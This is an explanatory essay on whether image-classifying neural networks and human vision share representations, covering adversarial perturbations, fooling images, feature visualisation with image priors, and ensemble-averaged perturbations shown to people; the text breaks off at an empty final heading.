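# Do neural networks and human vision share representations? Tests with synthesised and adversarial images

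## What would it mean for a network and a person to share a representation?

Research on shared visual representations examines whether artificial neural networks and the human visual system encode images in similar ways. Much of it uses ordinary photographs, but some tests use synthesised images. A researcher computes an image that has a chosen effect on a network, such as making it assign a high probability to the label "lion", and then shows the image to people. If people also favour "lion", the network and human vision have something in common. If they report only coloured static, the network is responding to something that means nothing to them. Vision scientists use these tests to judge how well networks model the brain, and machine-learning researchers use them to find out what a network has learned from its training images.

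### From pixels to labels

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. A classifier is a network that turns this list into a probability for each of a fixed set of labels. Many classifiers learn from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The layers between input and output are made of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of values from earlier units and applies a nonlinear function to the result. Training sets the weights. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) explain in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that any change to the image, even a little more red in one pixel, shifts the output probabilities slightly.

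A representation is the pattern of activity across a network's units as it processes an image. The whole pattern matters more than any single unit. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found no distinction between individual units in the upper layers and random mixtures of those units. In a brain, the corresponding pattern is the activity of neurons. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, use the term "representational alignment" for how much two systems' internal representations agree.

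Units in a network do not correspond one-to-one with neurons, so researchers cannot compare their activity unit by unit. Representational similarity analysis instead compares how each system relates images to one another. For every pair of images, it computes how different the two activity patterns are within one system (one minus their correlation). It does the same within the other system, then correlates the two sets of differences by rank. A high correlation means that both systems tend to represent the same pairs of images as similar and the same pairs as different. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) applies this method to human brain scans, recordings from macaques and people's similarity judgments.

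Photographs limit what such a comparison can show, though. A photograph of a lion shows its outline, its tawny fur and often dry grass behind it. A system that encodes only the fur and a system that encodes only the outline may both place two lion photographs close together.

### Why accuracy on photographs cannot settle the question

In 2012 a network called AlexNet won the annual ImageNet contest. Its five best guesses missed the right label for 16.4% of the test images, compared with 25.8% for the previous year's winner, which was not a deep network. By 2023 the best networks missed fewer than 1%, according to *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (Wichmann and Geirhos, 2023). This accuracy doesn't show that the networks use the features people use, because a photograph can usually be labelled correctly from several different features.

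In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. Every training star was at the top right or bottom left of its picture and every moon at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were also smaller. The network could therefore classify the pictures by shape, position or number of white pixels, and testing it on new pictures made the same way could not show which it used. When the researchers put the shapes in other places, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned position. Similarly, a network trained on photographs that mostly show cows on pasture may rely on the grass and mislabel a cow on a beach.

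*Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which owners tend to photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with SLR cameras. A network that picked up traces of the camera could sort pets from wild animals more accurately than one that used only the animals themselves, even though it would be less like human vision.

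A stricter comparison looks at which images a system gets wrong. Two independent observers who are each right 90% of the time will agree, both right or both wrong, on 82% of images by chance. Error consistency measures only agreement beyond that level. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, applied it to 45 vision models recognising objects from filled silhouettes. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the human observers, but only four matched the error consistency between people. All four were proprietary frontier models and more accurate than people, so high accuracy is compatible with human-like errors but does not guarantee them.

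Studies using other tasks and measures found similar results. *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness* (2025) compared 69 networks that estimate depth from a single photograph. The most accurate networks made errors that were similar to each other's but different from people's. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) decoded decisions from networks and brains, correlated them image by image, and found lower correlations for networks with higher ImageNet accuracy.

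### Three claims under one phrase

"They share a representation" can mean several things, and evidence for a weak version often passes for evidence for a strong one.

The weakest version is shared sensitivity, which means that both systems respond to some of the same features in the same direction, even if one responds much more strongly. Researchers can test this with images optimised towards a label, either photographs with a small computed change or pictures built up from noise. Any shift in people's answers towards the network's supports the claim. Veerabadran and colleagues frame their question this way. Both systems may be sensitive to a faint signal even if it dominates the network's decision and hardly ever decides a person's.

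A network and a person share an invariance if the same change in an image makes no difference to how either classifies it. For example, a system that gives a chair the same label whether it is lit from the left or the right is invariant to the direction of light. Shared invariances can be tested with model metamers, which are images synthesised to produce the same activity as a given photograph at a chosen layer of the network, while being free to differ in every other way. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) reason that if people have all the network's invariances, they should recognise each metamer as the same kind of object as the photograph. People may also have invariances that the network lacks, which this test would not reveal.

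A network and a person could also share category boundaries. A boundary divides the images that a system labels "cat" from those it labels "dog", including images that no camera would take. Researchers can test whether the boundaries match by showing people controversial stimuli, which are images that two networks confidently label differently. A person's answer can match at most one of the networks, so each image provides evidence against at least one of them.

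A network and a person can share a sensitivity without sharing invariances or category boundaries. Suppose a person tells cats from dogs mostly by outline and a little by fur, while a network uses only fur. Doglike fur moves both towards "dog", so they share a sensitivity. Changing the outline can flip the person's answer but not the network's, so the network has an invariance that the person lacks. A cat's outline filled with dog fur is a cat to the person and a dog to the network, so their boundaries also differ. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) raise this problem about the published evidence in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They argue that an effect that carries over from networks to people can come from partial correspondence and does not establish that the boundaries agree.

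### The gradient with respect to pixels

Most of these images are made by computing a gradient. In training, the algorithm computes how much a small increase in each of the network's weights would raise or lower the error, then adjusts the weights while the pictures stay fixed. In image synthesis, the weights stay fixed, and the algorithm computes how much a small increase in each pixel value would raise a chosen score, such as the log-probability of "lion". *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, describes the result as a direction in the space of images, with one pixel slightly darker and another slightly lighter. A single backward pass through the network yields all 150,528 derivatives, one for each pixel value. The researcher shifts the image a short way in that direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats. In one example from Golan and colleagues, 373 such steps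 turned noise into an image that one network classifies as a 7 and another as a 3.

A purely linear classifier shows why tiny changes can have large effects. Let the score be a weighted sum of the pixel values,

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, with n = 150,528,

where each pixel value lies between 0 and 1 and each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The gradient with respect to the pixels is simply the list of weights. An ordinary 8-bit image file stores 256 levels per value, so the smallest change it can record is 1/255, or about 0.004. Now raise every value that has a positive weight by 1/255, and lower every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change adds a little to the score and none cancels another:

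150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

Next, choose the direction of each change by coin toss. Roughly half the changes raise the score and half lower it, and the typical remainder grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

Every value in both altered images differs from the original by the same amount, but the aligned change moves the score 388 times as far as the random one. If a logistic function converts the score into a probability, the aligned change's shift of 5.9 can raise the probability of "dog" from 12% to 98%, while the random change leaves it at 12%.

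Szegedy and colleagues found the phenomenon before anyone had this explanation for it. They searched for the smallest change, measured over the whole image, that would make a network output a chosen wrong label. These small computed changes are called adversarial perturbations. The altered photographs looked the same as the originals to people, but AlexNet labelled a series of them, including one of a school bus, "ostrich". Networks with other architectures and networks trained on different pictures also mislabelled many such images.

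Early explanations blamed extreme nonlinearity in deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued the reverse: the networks are too linear. If the weights have average size m and each of n inputs may change by ε, a linear score can grow by εmn. More inputs mean a larger total effect, although no single input changes by more than before. On this view one step should be enough, so they took the gradient of the error with respect to the pixels, kept only its signs and multiplied by ε:

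η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here J is the error and η the perturbation. A step about as large as the smallest 8-bit level changed the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gave an image of a panda to "gibbon". The same method, with a much larger step, raised the error rate of a linear classifier for handwritten 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%, and the pattern it added had no visible relation to either digit. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the success of classifiers on natural images to a "Potemkin village". They also trained networks on perturbed images to make the networks harder to fool, a practice known as adversarial training.

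### How large is a small change?

Each study sets a budget, the largest change it allows, commonly measured in one of two ways. The ℓ∞ measure is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 measure is the straight-line distance between the two images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every value. If all n values change by the full ℓ∞ budget ε, the ℓ2 distance is ε√n, or about 388ε for a 224×224 colour image. For comparison, *Ironing Out the Squiggles* puts the typical ℓ2 distance between two ImageNet photographs at about 130.

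| Change to every value (ℓ∞) | ℓ2 distance | Share of the typical distance between two photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 1.5 | 1% |
| 2/255 | 3.0 | 2% |
| 4/255 | 6.1 | 5% |
| 16/255 | 24.3 | 19% |
| 32/255 | 48.7 | 37% |

The conversion gives the largest ℓ2 distance that an ℓ∞ budget permits. It cannot be reversed, because an ℓ2 budget does not fix how the change is spread across the image. A distance of 3 can be a faint change to the whole picture, or three pixels that flip from black to white with the rest unchanged. Some authors also state ε on the 0–255 scale, so a budget of "16" means 16/255.

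### Made on networks, tested on people

To compute a gradient, a researcher needs every weight in the system. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that nobody has that kind of access to a brain. Researchers therefore make the images on networks and test them on people. These tests depend on transfer, the effect of an image on a system that was not used to make it. The finding that perturbations transfer between networks gave researchers a reason to try them on people.

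This asymmetry matters when transfer fails. An image optimised against one network exploits that network's quirks. Individual people may have quirks of their own, a possibility that Reznik and colleagues take from the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, but this is very hard to test by targeting one person's visual system directly. A useful control is therefore to test the image on another network that was not used to make it. If that network's answers are no closer to the target than people's are, the failure provides little evidence about human vision in particular.

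Experiments usually infer people's internal representations from their answers, because the representations mostly can't be observed directly. The standard method is forced choice, in which a participant sees an image and must pick one label from a short list. Chance accuracy is 50% with two labels and 6.25% with the 16 categories that Feather and colleagues used. Because participants cannot decline to answer, even a weak influence can show up in their choices, but the cause can be ambiguous. Veerabadran and colleagues note that a dog picture perturbed towards "cat" may attract more "cat" answers merely because it has become a poorer picture of a dog. Golan and colleagues avoided forced choice by having participants rate the probability of each category separately, so participants could reject every category.

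When a network is scored on how well it predicts people's answers, chance is the bottom of the scale, and the top is seldom 100% because people disagree about the same picture. If seven people in ten call an image a lion and three call it a frog, no single prediction can match more than 70% of their answers. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach given such disagreement. *Testing, explaining, and exploring models of facial expressions of emotions* estimates it from how much the labels for one stimulus vary between participants. Reznik and colleagues collected ten two-way answers for each of 1,008 images and estimated lower and upper bounds on the ceiling. The majority vote of the other nine participants predicted a person's answer 85.9% of the time, which is the lower bound. Including that person's own vote raised the figure to 88.1%, the upper bound. With enough participants,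 a network that predicted 60% of the answers in such an experiment would be clearly better than chance, but it would have covered only a little over a quarter of the distance from chance (50%) to the ceiling.

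## What appears when an image is optimised to please one network?

Feature visualisation means computing an image that strongly activates a chosen part of a network, so that people can judge from it what that part responds to. The part may be an output, such as the score for "lion", or a unit in a middle layer. The simplest version of the method produces nothing recognisable until researchers add constraints. A lion in the image would suggest that the network has learned something about how lions look, but the constraints make it hard to tell how much of the lion came from the network.

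### The objective and the algorithm

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, write the task as a search for the image x* with the highest activation minus a penalty:

x* = argmaxₓ [a(x) − R(x)]

Here a(x) is the activation of the chosen unit, and R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image departs from some property of natural images, such as smoothness. In practice, an operation r that makes the image slightly more regular, such as a light blur, replaces the penalty. The algorithm runs as follows.

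1. Start with random noise, or with the average training photograph plus a little noise.
2. Add the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, multiplied by a step size η, to the image.
3. Apply r.
4. Return to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of rounds or once the activation is high enough.

Each round applies the update x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x). The same gradient produces adversarial perturbations, but here no budget keeps the image close to a starting photograph.

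When the target is a class, researchers can maximise either its probability or the raw score from which the network computes that probability. The choice matters because the probabilities of all classes add up to 1, so the probability of "lion" can also rise when the scores for other classes fall.

### Why the bare version produces noise

Optimising an image without a penalty usually produces high-frequency noise, meaning values that alternate sharply over a few pixels. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that plain optimisation still often produces such artefacts, and that they resemble those in adversarial examples.

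Part of the reason is that so many images satisfy the network. A 224 by 224 colour picture has 150,528 values. At 8 bits each, they allow 256^150,528 different pictures, a number with more than 362,000 digits. A high score for "lion" places only one condition on those values. Photographs of lions meet it, but so do vastly more images that look like nothing and are unlike anything in the training set. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, call such networks essentially "unspecified" outside the domain of natural images. Gradient ascent from noise stops at whichever high-scoring image it reaches, and nothing in the score favours images that look like photographs.

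This explains why the image looks like nothing in particular, but not why it is full of fine detail. Yosinski and colleagues tentatively suggest that the weights between the network's first two layers are responsible. The first layer of a network like AlexNet contains edge detectors, some for gradual changes in brightness (low frequencies) and some for fine ones (high frequencies). On photographs, the five lowest-frequency detectors had an average activation of 90, and the five highest-frequency detectors only 5.4. The second layer may therefore need larger weights on the high-frequency detectors for fine detail to affect it. The gradient travels backwards through the same weights, so it would be larger for fine detail. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, add that the noise appears less often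 in robust networks, whose images a later section examines.

### Fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, showed that a network can confidently label images that people can't recognise, although they had hoped to produce recognisable pictures. They mainly used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradient. The algorithm keeps the best image so far for each class. It repeatedly picks one of these images, changes it at random and runs the new version through the network. If the network gives the new version a higher probability for any class than it gave that class's current best, the new version replaces it.

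The images were encoded in two ways. In the direct encoding, each pixel value mutates independently, so the images begin as static and still look irregular when evolution ends. In the indirect encoding, the computer evolves a small function that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Sines and bell curves in the function produce repetition and symmetry.

| Images | Network | Median confidence |
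|---|---|---|
| Direct encoding, 200 generations | LeNet (handwritten digits) | 99.99% |
| Indirect encoding, 200 generations | LeNet | 99.99% |
| Direct encoding, 20,000 generations | AlexNet (ImageNet) | 21.59% |
| Indirect encoding, 5,000 generations | AlexNet | 88.11% |
| Photographs that the network labels correctly | AlexNet | 86.7% |

Evolving pixels directly failed for most ImageNet classes, but it produced images that the network classified with at least 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000. Gradient ascent gave a third kind of fooling image. Nguyen and colleagues ran it on AlexNet until the network's confidence in the target class reached 99.99%, and the resulting images were mostly unrecognisable.

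The indirectly encoded images contained colours and patterns associated with their labels. The one for "starfish" had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the one for "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many images repeated one motif across the whole picture, and when the researchers removed some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell a little. A network that relied on the overall structure of objects should become less confident when one part appears dozens of times. Nguyen and colleagues took this as a sign that networks tend to learn smaller features rather than whole objects.

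Some of these features were common to several networks. Two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same top label to 64.4% of the fooling images. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different architectures, agreed on the top label for only 17% to 21%.

The leading explanation in "Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled" is that a classifier learns only to separate classes of images. The region it assigns to "lion" can extend far beyond anything that looks like a lion, and an image deep inside that region can get a higher probability than a real photograph near its edge. The networks were also retrained with fooling images, which people cannot recognise but networks classify confidently, as an extra class. For digits, evolution still found new fooling images after 15 rounds of retraining. For ImageNet, a single round cut the median confidence from 88.1%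 to 11.7%, but the new network had partly learned to detect the style of the image encoding. It also assigned 45 of 70 recognisable pictures in that style to the extra class.

### How image priors turn noise into pictures

Yosinski and Clune, with other colleagues, soon proposed a more hopeful reading, which was that earlier attempts had failed because their constraints were too weak. Bayes' rule shows what the bare objective leaves out:

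log p(image | lion) = log p(lion | image) + log p(image) + constant

A classifier supplies only the first term on the right, so an image prior stands in for the second, which is how probable the image is as a natural image.

Yosinski and colleagues used four simple priors. One shrinks all pixel values slightly at each step to limit extreme values. Another blurs the image every few steps. The other two set pixels to zero if they are faint or contribute little to the activation. Together, these priors produced recognisable gorillas, and beetles with structure spanning more than 100 pixels. The researchers tried 300 random combinations of settings and picked four by looking at the results. They report that one can nearly always guess the class from a set of such images, but this was their own judgement of images they had selected.

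Mahendran and Vedaldi penalise total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Take a row of 224 grey values, and square each difference before adding:

- A faint alternation between 0.4 and 0.6 costs 223 × 0.2² ≈ 8.9.
- A smooth ramp from 0 to 1 costs 223 × (1/223)² ≈ 0.004.
- A single sharp edge from 0 to 1 costs 1.

The penalty for the alternation is about 2,000 times that for the ramp, so the optimisation removes fine noise and keeps gradual shading. The penalty for the edge is also far larger than that for the ramp, so this kind of smoothing softens real outlines too.

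Jitter shifts the image by a few random pixels before each optimisation step. Fine noise that raises the activation in one position may lower it one pixel away, so its gains tend to cancel over many steps. A large shape raises the activation almost as much in either position. In Mahendran and Vedaldi's image for the "tree frog" output of AlexNet, jitter brought out larger and crisper structures. *SALVE* (2025), a method for editing a network's internal features, synthesises images using random shifts, scaling, rotation and cropping, with penalties on large pixel values and total variation. Synthesis at several resolutions at once, described in the next section, also reduces fine noise.

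Fourier methods use the fact that any image is a sum of waves of light and dark, from broad to fine. They optimise the waves rather than the pixels, and scale up the broad ones so that each step changes them most. Fel and colleagues found that this no longer suffices for newer networks. Images that they optimised this way for the 1,000 classes of a vision transformer, a recent type of network, still had much more fine detail than photographs do. Their own method, MACO, represents the image as

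x = F⁻¹(r · e^{iφ})

where F⁻¹ turns waves back into pixels, r holds the strength of each wave and φ its phase, which determines where its peaks fall. MACO fixes r at the average for natural images and optimises only φ, because people recognise objects mainly from phase. The picture therefore has a natural mix of coarse and fine detail at every step.

A pretrained generator is a much stronger prior. It is a second network that has learned to turn a list of numbers z into a realistic picture G(z). The researcher changes z instead of the pixels and looks for the z that maximises a(G(z)), so every candidate already looks much like a photograph. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step they also move the picture towards a higher activation s of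 the chosen feature. The method aims to draw images from the distribution

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

where p(x) is the diffusion model's estimate of how probable x is as a natural image. At β = 0 the network under study has no influence and the result is an ordinary picture. As β grows, the activation counts for more.

### Does the prior or the network supply the picture?

In this formula, p(x) comes from one network and s(x) from another, but a viewer sees only the combined result. Fel and colleagues consider it impossible to separate the two contributions when the prior is a generator. Zhou and colleagues point out that any penalty also acts as a hidden prior, so the smooth surfaces in a visualisation may reflect the total-variation penalty rather than anything the network has learned.

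A good generator tends to produce recognisable pictures anyway, so only a picture's subject can be evidence about the network. Even that evidence may be weak. If the generator makes only believable photographs, looking for the one with the highest "lion" score is much like searching a huge photo collection. Finding a lion then confirms that the network labels photographs of lions correctly, which its accuracy had already shown. Priors that contain no information about objects, such as blur or a fixed mix of frequencies, allow a more informative test. If a beetle appears under one of these priors, the arrangement of its parts is very unlikely to have come from the prior.

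A prior that makes images look natural can also hide what the network responds to. When Fel and colleagues removed both the random crops and the added noise from MACO, the activation of the target class rose from 5.05 to 11.7, but the images moved further from real photographs by their measure. They accept that an image may have to look unnatural to reveal a spurious feature, one that occurs alongside a class but isn't part of it.

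One control would keep the prior and swap the trained network for a copy with random weights. If object-like parts still appeared, the prior must have supplied them, but if only smooth blotches remained, the parts came from training. With a generator as prior, the pictures would look realistic even with random weights, so the researcher would have to check whether they matched their target labels more often than chance.

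Another control keeps the network fixed and changes the prior. Zhou and colleagues took 100 features of DINOv3, a network that learns from images without labels, and tuned three methods to reach similar activations. Four people, who did not know which method had made the images, rated how clearly each set showed a shared meaning, on a scale from 1 to 4. MACO averaged 1.92, a diffusion method that steers the picture through a text prompt averaged 1.95, and their own method averaged 2.92. Because the network and features stayed the same, the gap of about one point came from the method. Four raters are few, but the size of the gap shows how little one can infer about a network from an unclear visualisation. *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) makes a similar comparison for targets that its method predicts from recordings of electrical brain activity. It renders the same targets by direct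 pixel optimisation, with a generator that starts from random weights, and with a pretrained diffusion model, to illustrate how the prior affects plausibility and fidelity.

Visitors to the website PicBreeder evolve pictures by choosing the ones they like, with the same indirect encoding that Nguyen and colleagues used. Some of these pictures became recognisable objects, and AlexNet's top label was often related to the name the visitor had given. The encoding, which acts as the prior, can therefore produce pictures that both people and the network recognise, but selecting images by the network's confidence favoured unrecognisable ones. This points to the network's score, rather than the prior, as the cause. The comparison is inexact because visitors followed their own taste, while the evolutionary algorithm had to find an image for each of 1,000 fixed classes.

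Even a recognisable visualisation may reveal little about how the network processes photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a small circuit that distinguishes photographs from visualisations with 99.49% accuracy and sends them along different routes through a classifier. They could then make the visualisations show anything they liked, including the Mona Lisa. When they changed the visualisations of the whole last layer, the classifier's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also found that visualisations and photographs take largely different paths through ordinary networks. An image can therefore look like a lion to people and get a high "lion" score without producing the same activity in the middle layers as a photograph of a lion.

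*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) makes similarity to real photographs part of the objective. It adjusts the image until the distribution of activations in several layers matches that for 50 photographs of the target class, instead of maximising a score. The results were tested on CLIP, a separate network trained on images and captions. CLIP's top answer was the right class for 66.6% of the VITAL images made on the network ResNet50, against 12.9% for images made with MACO, an earlier method, and 69.1% for photographs. However, the photographs that guide VITAL already show the target class. A recognisable result therefore shows that the network's layers retain a good deal of what those photographs look like, but it does not show that the network's "lion" output alone specifies a lion.

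Results for the same method also vary between studies. Fel and colleagues made MACO images on ResNetV2, and six other classifiers labelled 82% to 97% of them correctly. Görgün and colleagues made MACO images on a related network, ResNet50, which labelled only 29% of them correctly. The networks and image sizes differed, so neither result describes MACO in general.

### How well people understand the pictures

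Fel and colleagues tested whether visualisations helped 174 people predict a network's responses. Participants saw visualisations for one class output, then two copies of a photograph with a different part covered in each, and judged which copy would activate the output more. People who had seen MACO images did better than those who had seen the older Fourier images. The Fourier images gave no significant advantage over seeing no visualisation.

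Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to name what an image showed without any hint, and measured how close each answer was in meaning to the true class. The median similarity for VITAL was more than 0.2 higher than for the other methods. Among the worst 5% of images, VITAL scored close to 0.5 and the others about 0.25. Free naming avoids a weakness of the study's easier task, in which participants rated how well an image fitted a label they had already read.

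In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured a weakness of two-way choice tests. In a common version of the test, people see images that activate a feature strongly and others that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images also activates it strongly. The researchers replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry almost no information about the feature. Accuracy should have fallen to chance, 50%, but participants still scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because they could use the weakly activating examples to rule out the wrong answer.

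In the main study, participants therefore clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected a feature to respond, or described the feature in their own words. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people on six vision transformers. Each participant saw a MACO image together with nine photographs and heatmaps, so the results do not isolate the effect of the synthetic image. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, a network trained on labelled photographs scored 86. Four newer networks of about the same size, trained on captions or on images alone, scored between 71 and 80. DINOv2, one of these four, scored lowest of all, yet participants were more confident in their descriptions of its features than of any other network's.

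## Do images optimised against several networks look right to people?

An image optimised on one network may exploit features that no other network uses. Optimising it on several networks at once (an ensemble) reduces the influence of these features, because each raises only one network's score. The remaining features might be closer to those people use. Some images made this way are easy to recognise, but this is usually due in part to an image prior or a starting photograph, and few of the studies showed their images to people.

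### What averaging removes

Suppose each network's gradient with respect to the pixels has two parts:

gᵢ = s + pᵢ

The part s is common to all the networks, and pᵢ is private to network i. Averaging N gradients leaves s at its full length, but private parts that point in unrelated directions partly cancel, as the coin-toss changes did in the linear classifier described earlier. Their sum is about √N times as long as one private part, so their average is about 1/√N times as long. The table shows what happens if each private part starts out ten times as long as the shared part.

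| Networks averaged | Length of private remainder (shared part = 1) | Shared part's portion of the squared length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1% |
| 3 | 5.8 | 3% |
| 100 | 1 | 50% |
| 270 | 0.6 | 73% |

With three networks, private features still make up most of the average. The shared part becomes as long as the remainder only with 100 networks. A small ensemble should therefore make little visible difference, unless the networks share much more than this example assumes.

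Networks seem to learn a mixture of common and private features. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks of AlexNet's basic design on ImageNet from different random starting weights. All four reached between 58.6% and 58.9% accuracy. They then paired each unit in one network with the unit in another whose activity on photographs was most similar. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3, so some features appeared in both networks and others in only one. These comparisons concern units rather than gradients, so they don't measure the length of the part of a gradient that is private to one network.

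A more serious difficulty is that s contains whatever the networks share with one another, which need not be what they share with people. It can be split again, into features that people also use (h) and features that only the networks have in common (m):

gᵢ = h + m + pᵢ

Adding networks shrinks the private remainder but doesn't change the ratio of h to m. If m is three times as long as h and at right angles to it, h makes up a tenth of the squared length of the shared part, however many networks are used.

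Shared training data is a likely source of m. In the earlier thought experiment about phones and SLR cameras, every network could learn the traces of the camera, and averaging would preserve them. The fooling images are a real example, because networks trained on the same photographs often gave them the same label. In other experiments, people seldom agreed with the labels that several networks shared for nonsense images, so separating h from m requires a test on people.

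*Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of the averaging argument for small perturbations. As the number of networks T grows, the image that works best on those T networks approaches the one that would work best on the whole population they come from, and the gap shrinks as 1/√T. The proof assumes that the networks are independent draws from that population, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge isn't strictly true of networks trained on ImageNet. The population contains only networks, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the image to work on people.

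Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of many ordinary networks conflict so much that their plain average shrinks towards zero and the optimisation stalls. They used methods that favour directions the networks agree on. The researchers judged that the perturbations looked more like the target object as the ensemble grew. Elsayed and colleagues also report that perturbations towards "dog" looked markedly less like a dog as they reduced the ensemble from ten networks to one.

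Features specific to one network can still be meaningful to people. A blog post, *Input Generation III*, adds the gradients of two classifiers, ResNet and GoogLeNet, and uses a smoothness prior. Its author judged the resulting images by eye to be as good as those from either network alone, or better. Subtracting one gradient from the other instead exaggerated the go-karts' roll bars, which appeared in ResNet's images but not in GoogLeNet's. People can recognise a roll bar as part of a go-kart, but averaging the gradients would weaken it along with the noise.

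### Object shapes from 270 networks

Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, tested the argument with 270 networks. They took 200 ImageNet photographs, ten from each of 20 classes, and made ten copies of each photograph with slightly different random noise. For each copy, they computed a separate perturbation for each network that pushed it away from the right label, which gave 2,700 perturbations per photograph. A perturbation from a single network looked like noise, but the average of all 2,700 showed the outline of a shark or a tree frog.

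Twelve people labelled each quarter of these averages, choosing from the 20 class names. They picked the class of the original photograph 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. The 80.7% excludes the highest and lowest scorer in each group. VGG-16, a classifier that had no part in making the perturbations, scored 56% on the averages and 5.5% on perturbations from one network. The researchers did not have the resources to show people the single-network versions, so only the machine result measures how much the averaging helped.

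Averaging across networks also made the perturbations from different methods more similar. Menn and colleagues used three gradient-based algorithms and compared the perturbations each produced for the same photograph, within the outline of the object. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. It was between 0.13 and 0.31 for a single network, and between 0.43 and 0.64 for the averages. This increase would be expected if averaging cancels the parts specific to each network and leaves a common part.

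The shapes, however, come from the photographs. Fading the frog in a picture is one way to make a network less confident that the picture shows a frog, and a perturbation that does this looks like the frog with light and dark reversed. Before the test, the researchers flipped the sign of each average perturbation and rescaled it to the brightness and contrast of ordinary photographs. The participants were therefore naming an object that was already in the picture. Their success shows that the networks' common evidence for "frog" lies largely in the visible frog, but not that the networks could be used to create a frog in a blank image.

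Another experiment supports the first of these conclusions. When Menn and colleagues applied the perturbations only inside the outline of the object, the average accuracy of four test networks fell from 81.8% to between 32% and 37%. When they perturbed only the background, accuracy fell only to between 61% and 69%, even though the background covered more of the picture.

Perturbations towards a chosen new label come closer to testing what the networks can add to an image, and their effects were subtler. Averaged perturbations from "hen" to "cock" enlarged and reddened the crest, and those from "Siamese cat" to "tiger" turned the fur orange and strengthened the stripes. Between very different classes, such as a car and a snake, the changes tended to cancel out. There are many ways to put a snake into a picture of a car. If one network's perturbation places the head on the left and another's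 on the right, the average shows neither clearly, although both networks may have learned what a snake's head looks like.

Optimising one image on all the networks together may avoid this problem. Once a faint head appears on the left, every network's gradient can strengthen it there. Menn and colleagues instead computed each perturbation separately and then averaged the results.

### Ink drawings found by random search

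White (2019), in *Shared Visual Abstractions*, wrote a program that composes drawings from ink strokes, without a starting photograph. It uses random search, not gradients, to find stroke positions, thicknesses and colours that raise the scores of six ImageNet classifiers for a target label. White then printed each drawing, photographed the print and gave the photograph to the networks.

A print made for the label "tick" got high scores from all six classifiers in the ensemble and from seven others not used in the search. One network outside the ensemble scored it higher than any of the 50 photographs of ticks in ImageNet's validation set. The strokes act as a strong prior, because a few bold marks can't reproduce fine pixel noise. But the strokes contain no information about ticks, so their arrangement must come from the networks' scores.

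All thirteen networks were trained on ImageNet, so this transfer could depend on quirks of that dataset. In a separate project, White trained networks on photographs of human eyes and used them to make a drawing. Google's commercial image-labelling service, whose training data are not public, suggested the labels "Face", "Eye", "Eyebrow" and "Eyelash" for it. This makes it less likely that the transfer depends on quirks of one dataset, at least for that drawing.

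White also surveyed twelve students who did not know the research. They saw four pairs of drawings, each pair made for one class, and labelled each pair as chicken, tripod, cabbage or starfish. All twelve got all four right. A student who assigned the four labels at random, using each once, would have a 1 in 24 chance of getting them all right, so luck can't explain twelve perfect scores.

The test was still easy, because the four options are so different that crude cues are enough to tell them apart. A student who spots the starfish's arms and the tripod's legs has only two labels left for the other two pairs. The survey therefore shows that each pair looked more like its own label than like three very different ones, but not whether anyone would have thought of a cabbage without reading the word, or would have preferred "cabbage" to "lettuce".

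### Many resolutions and three networks

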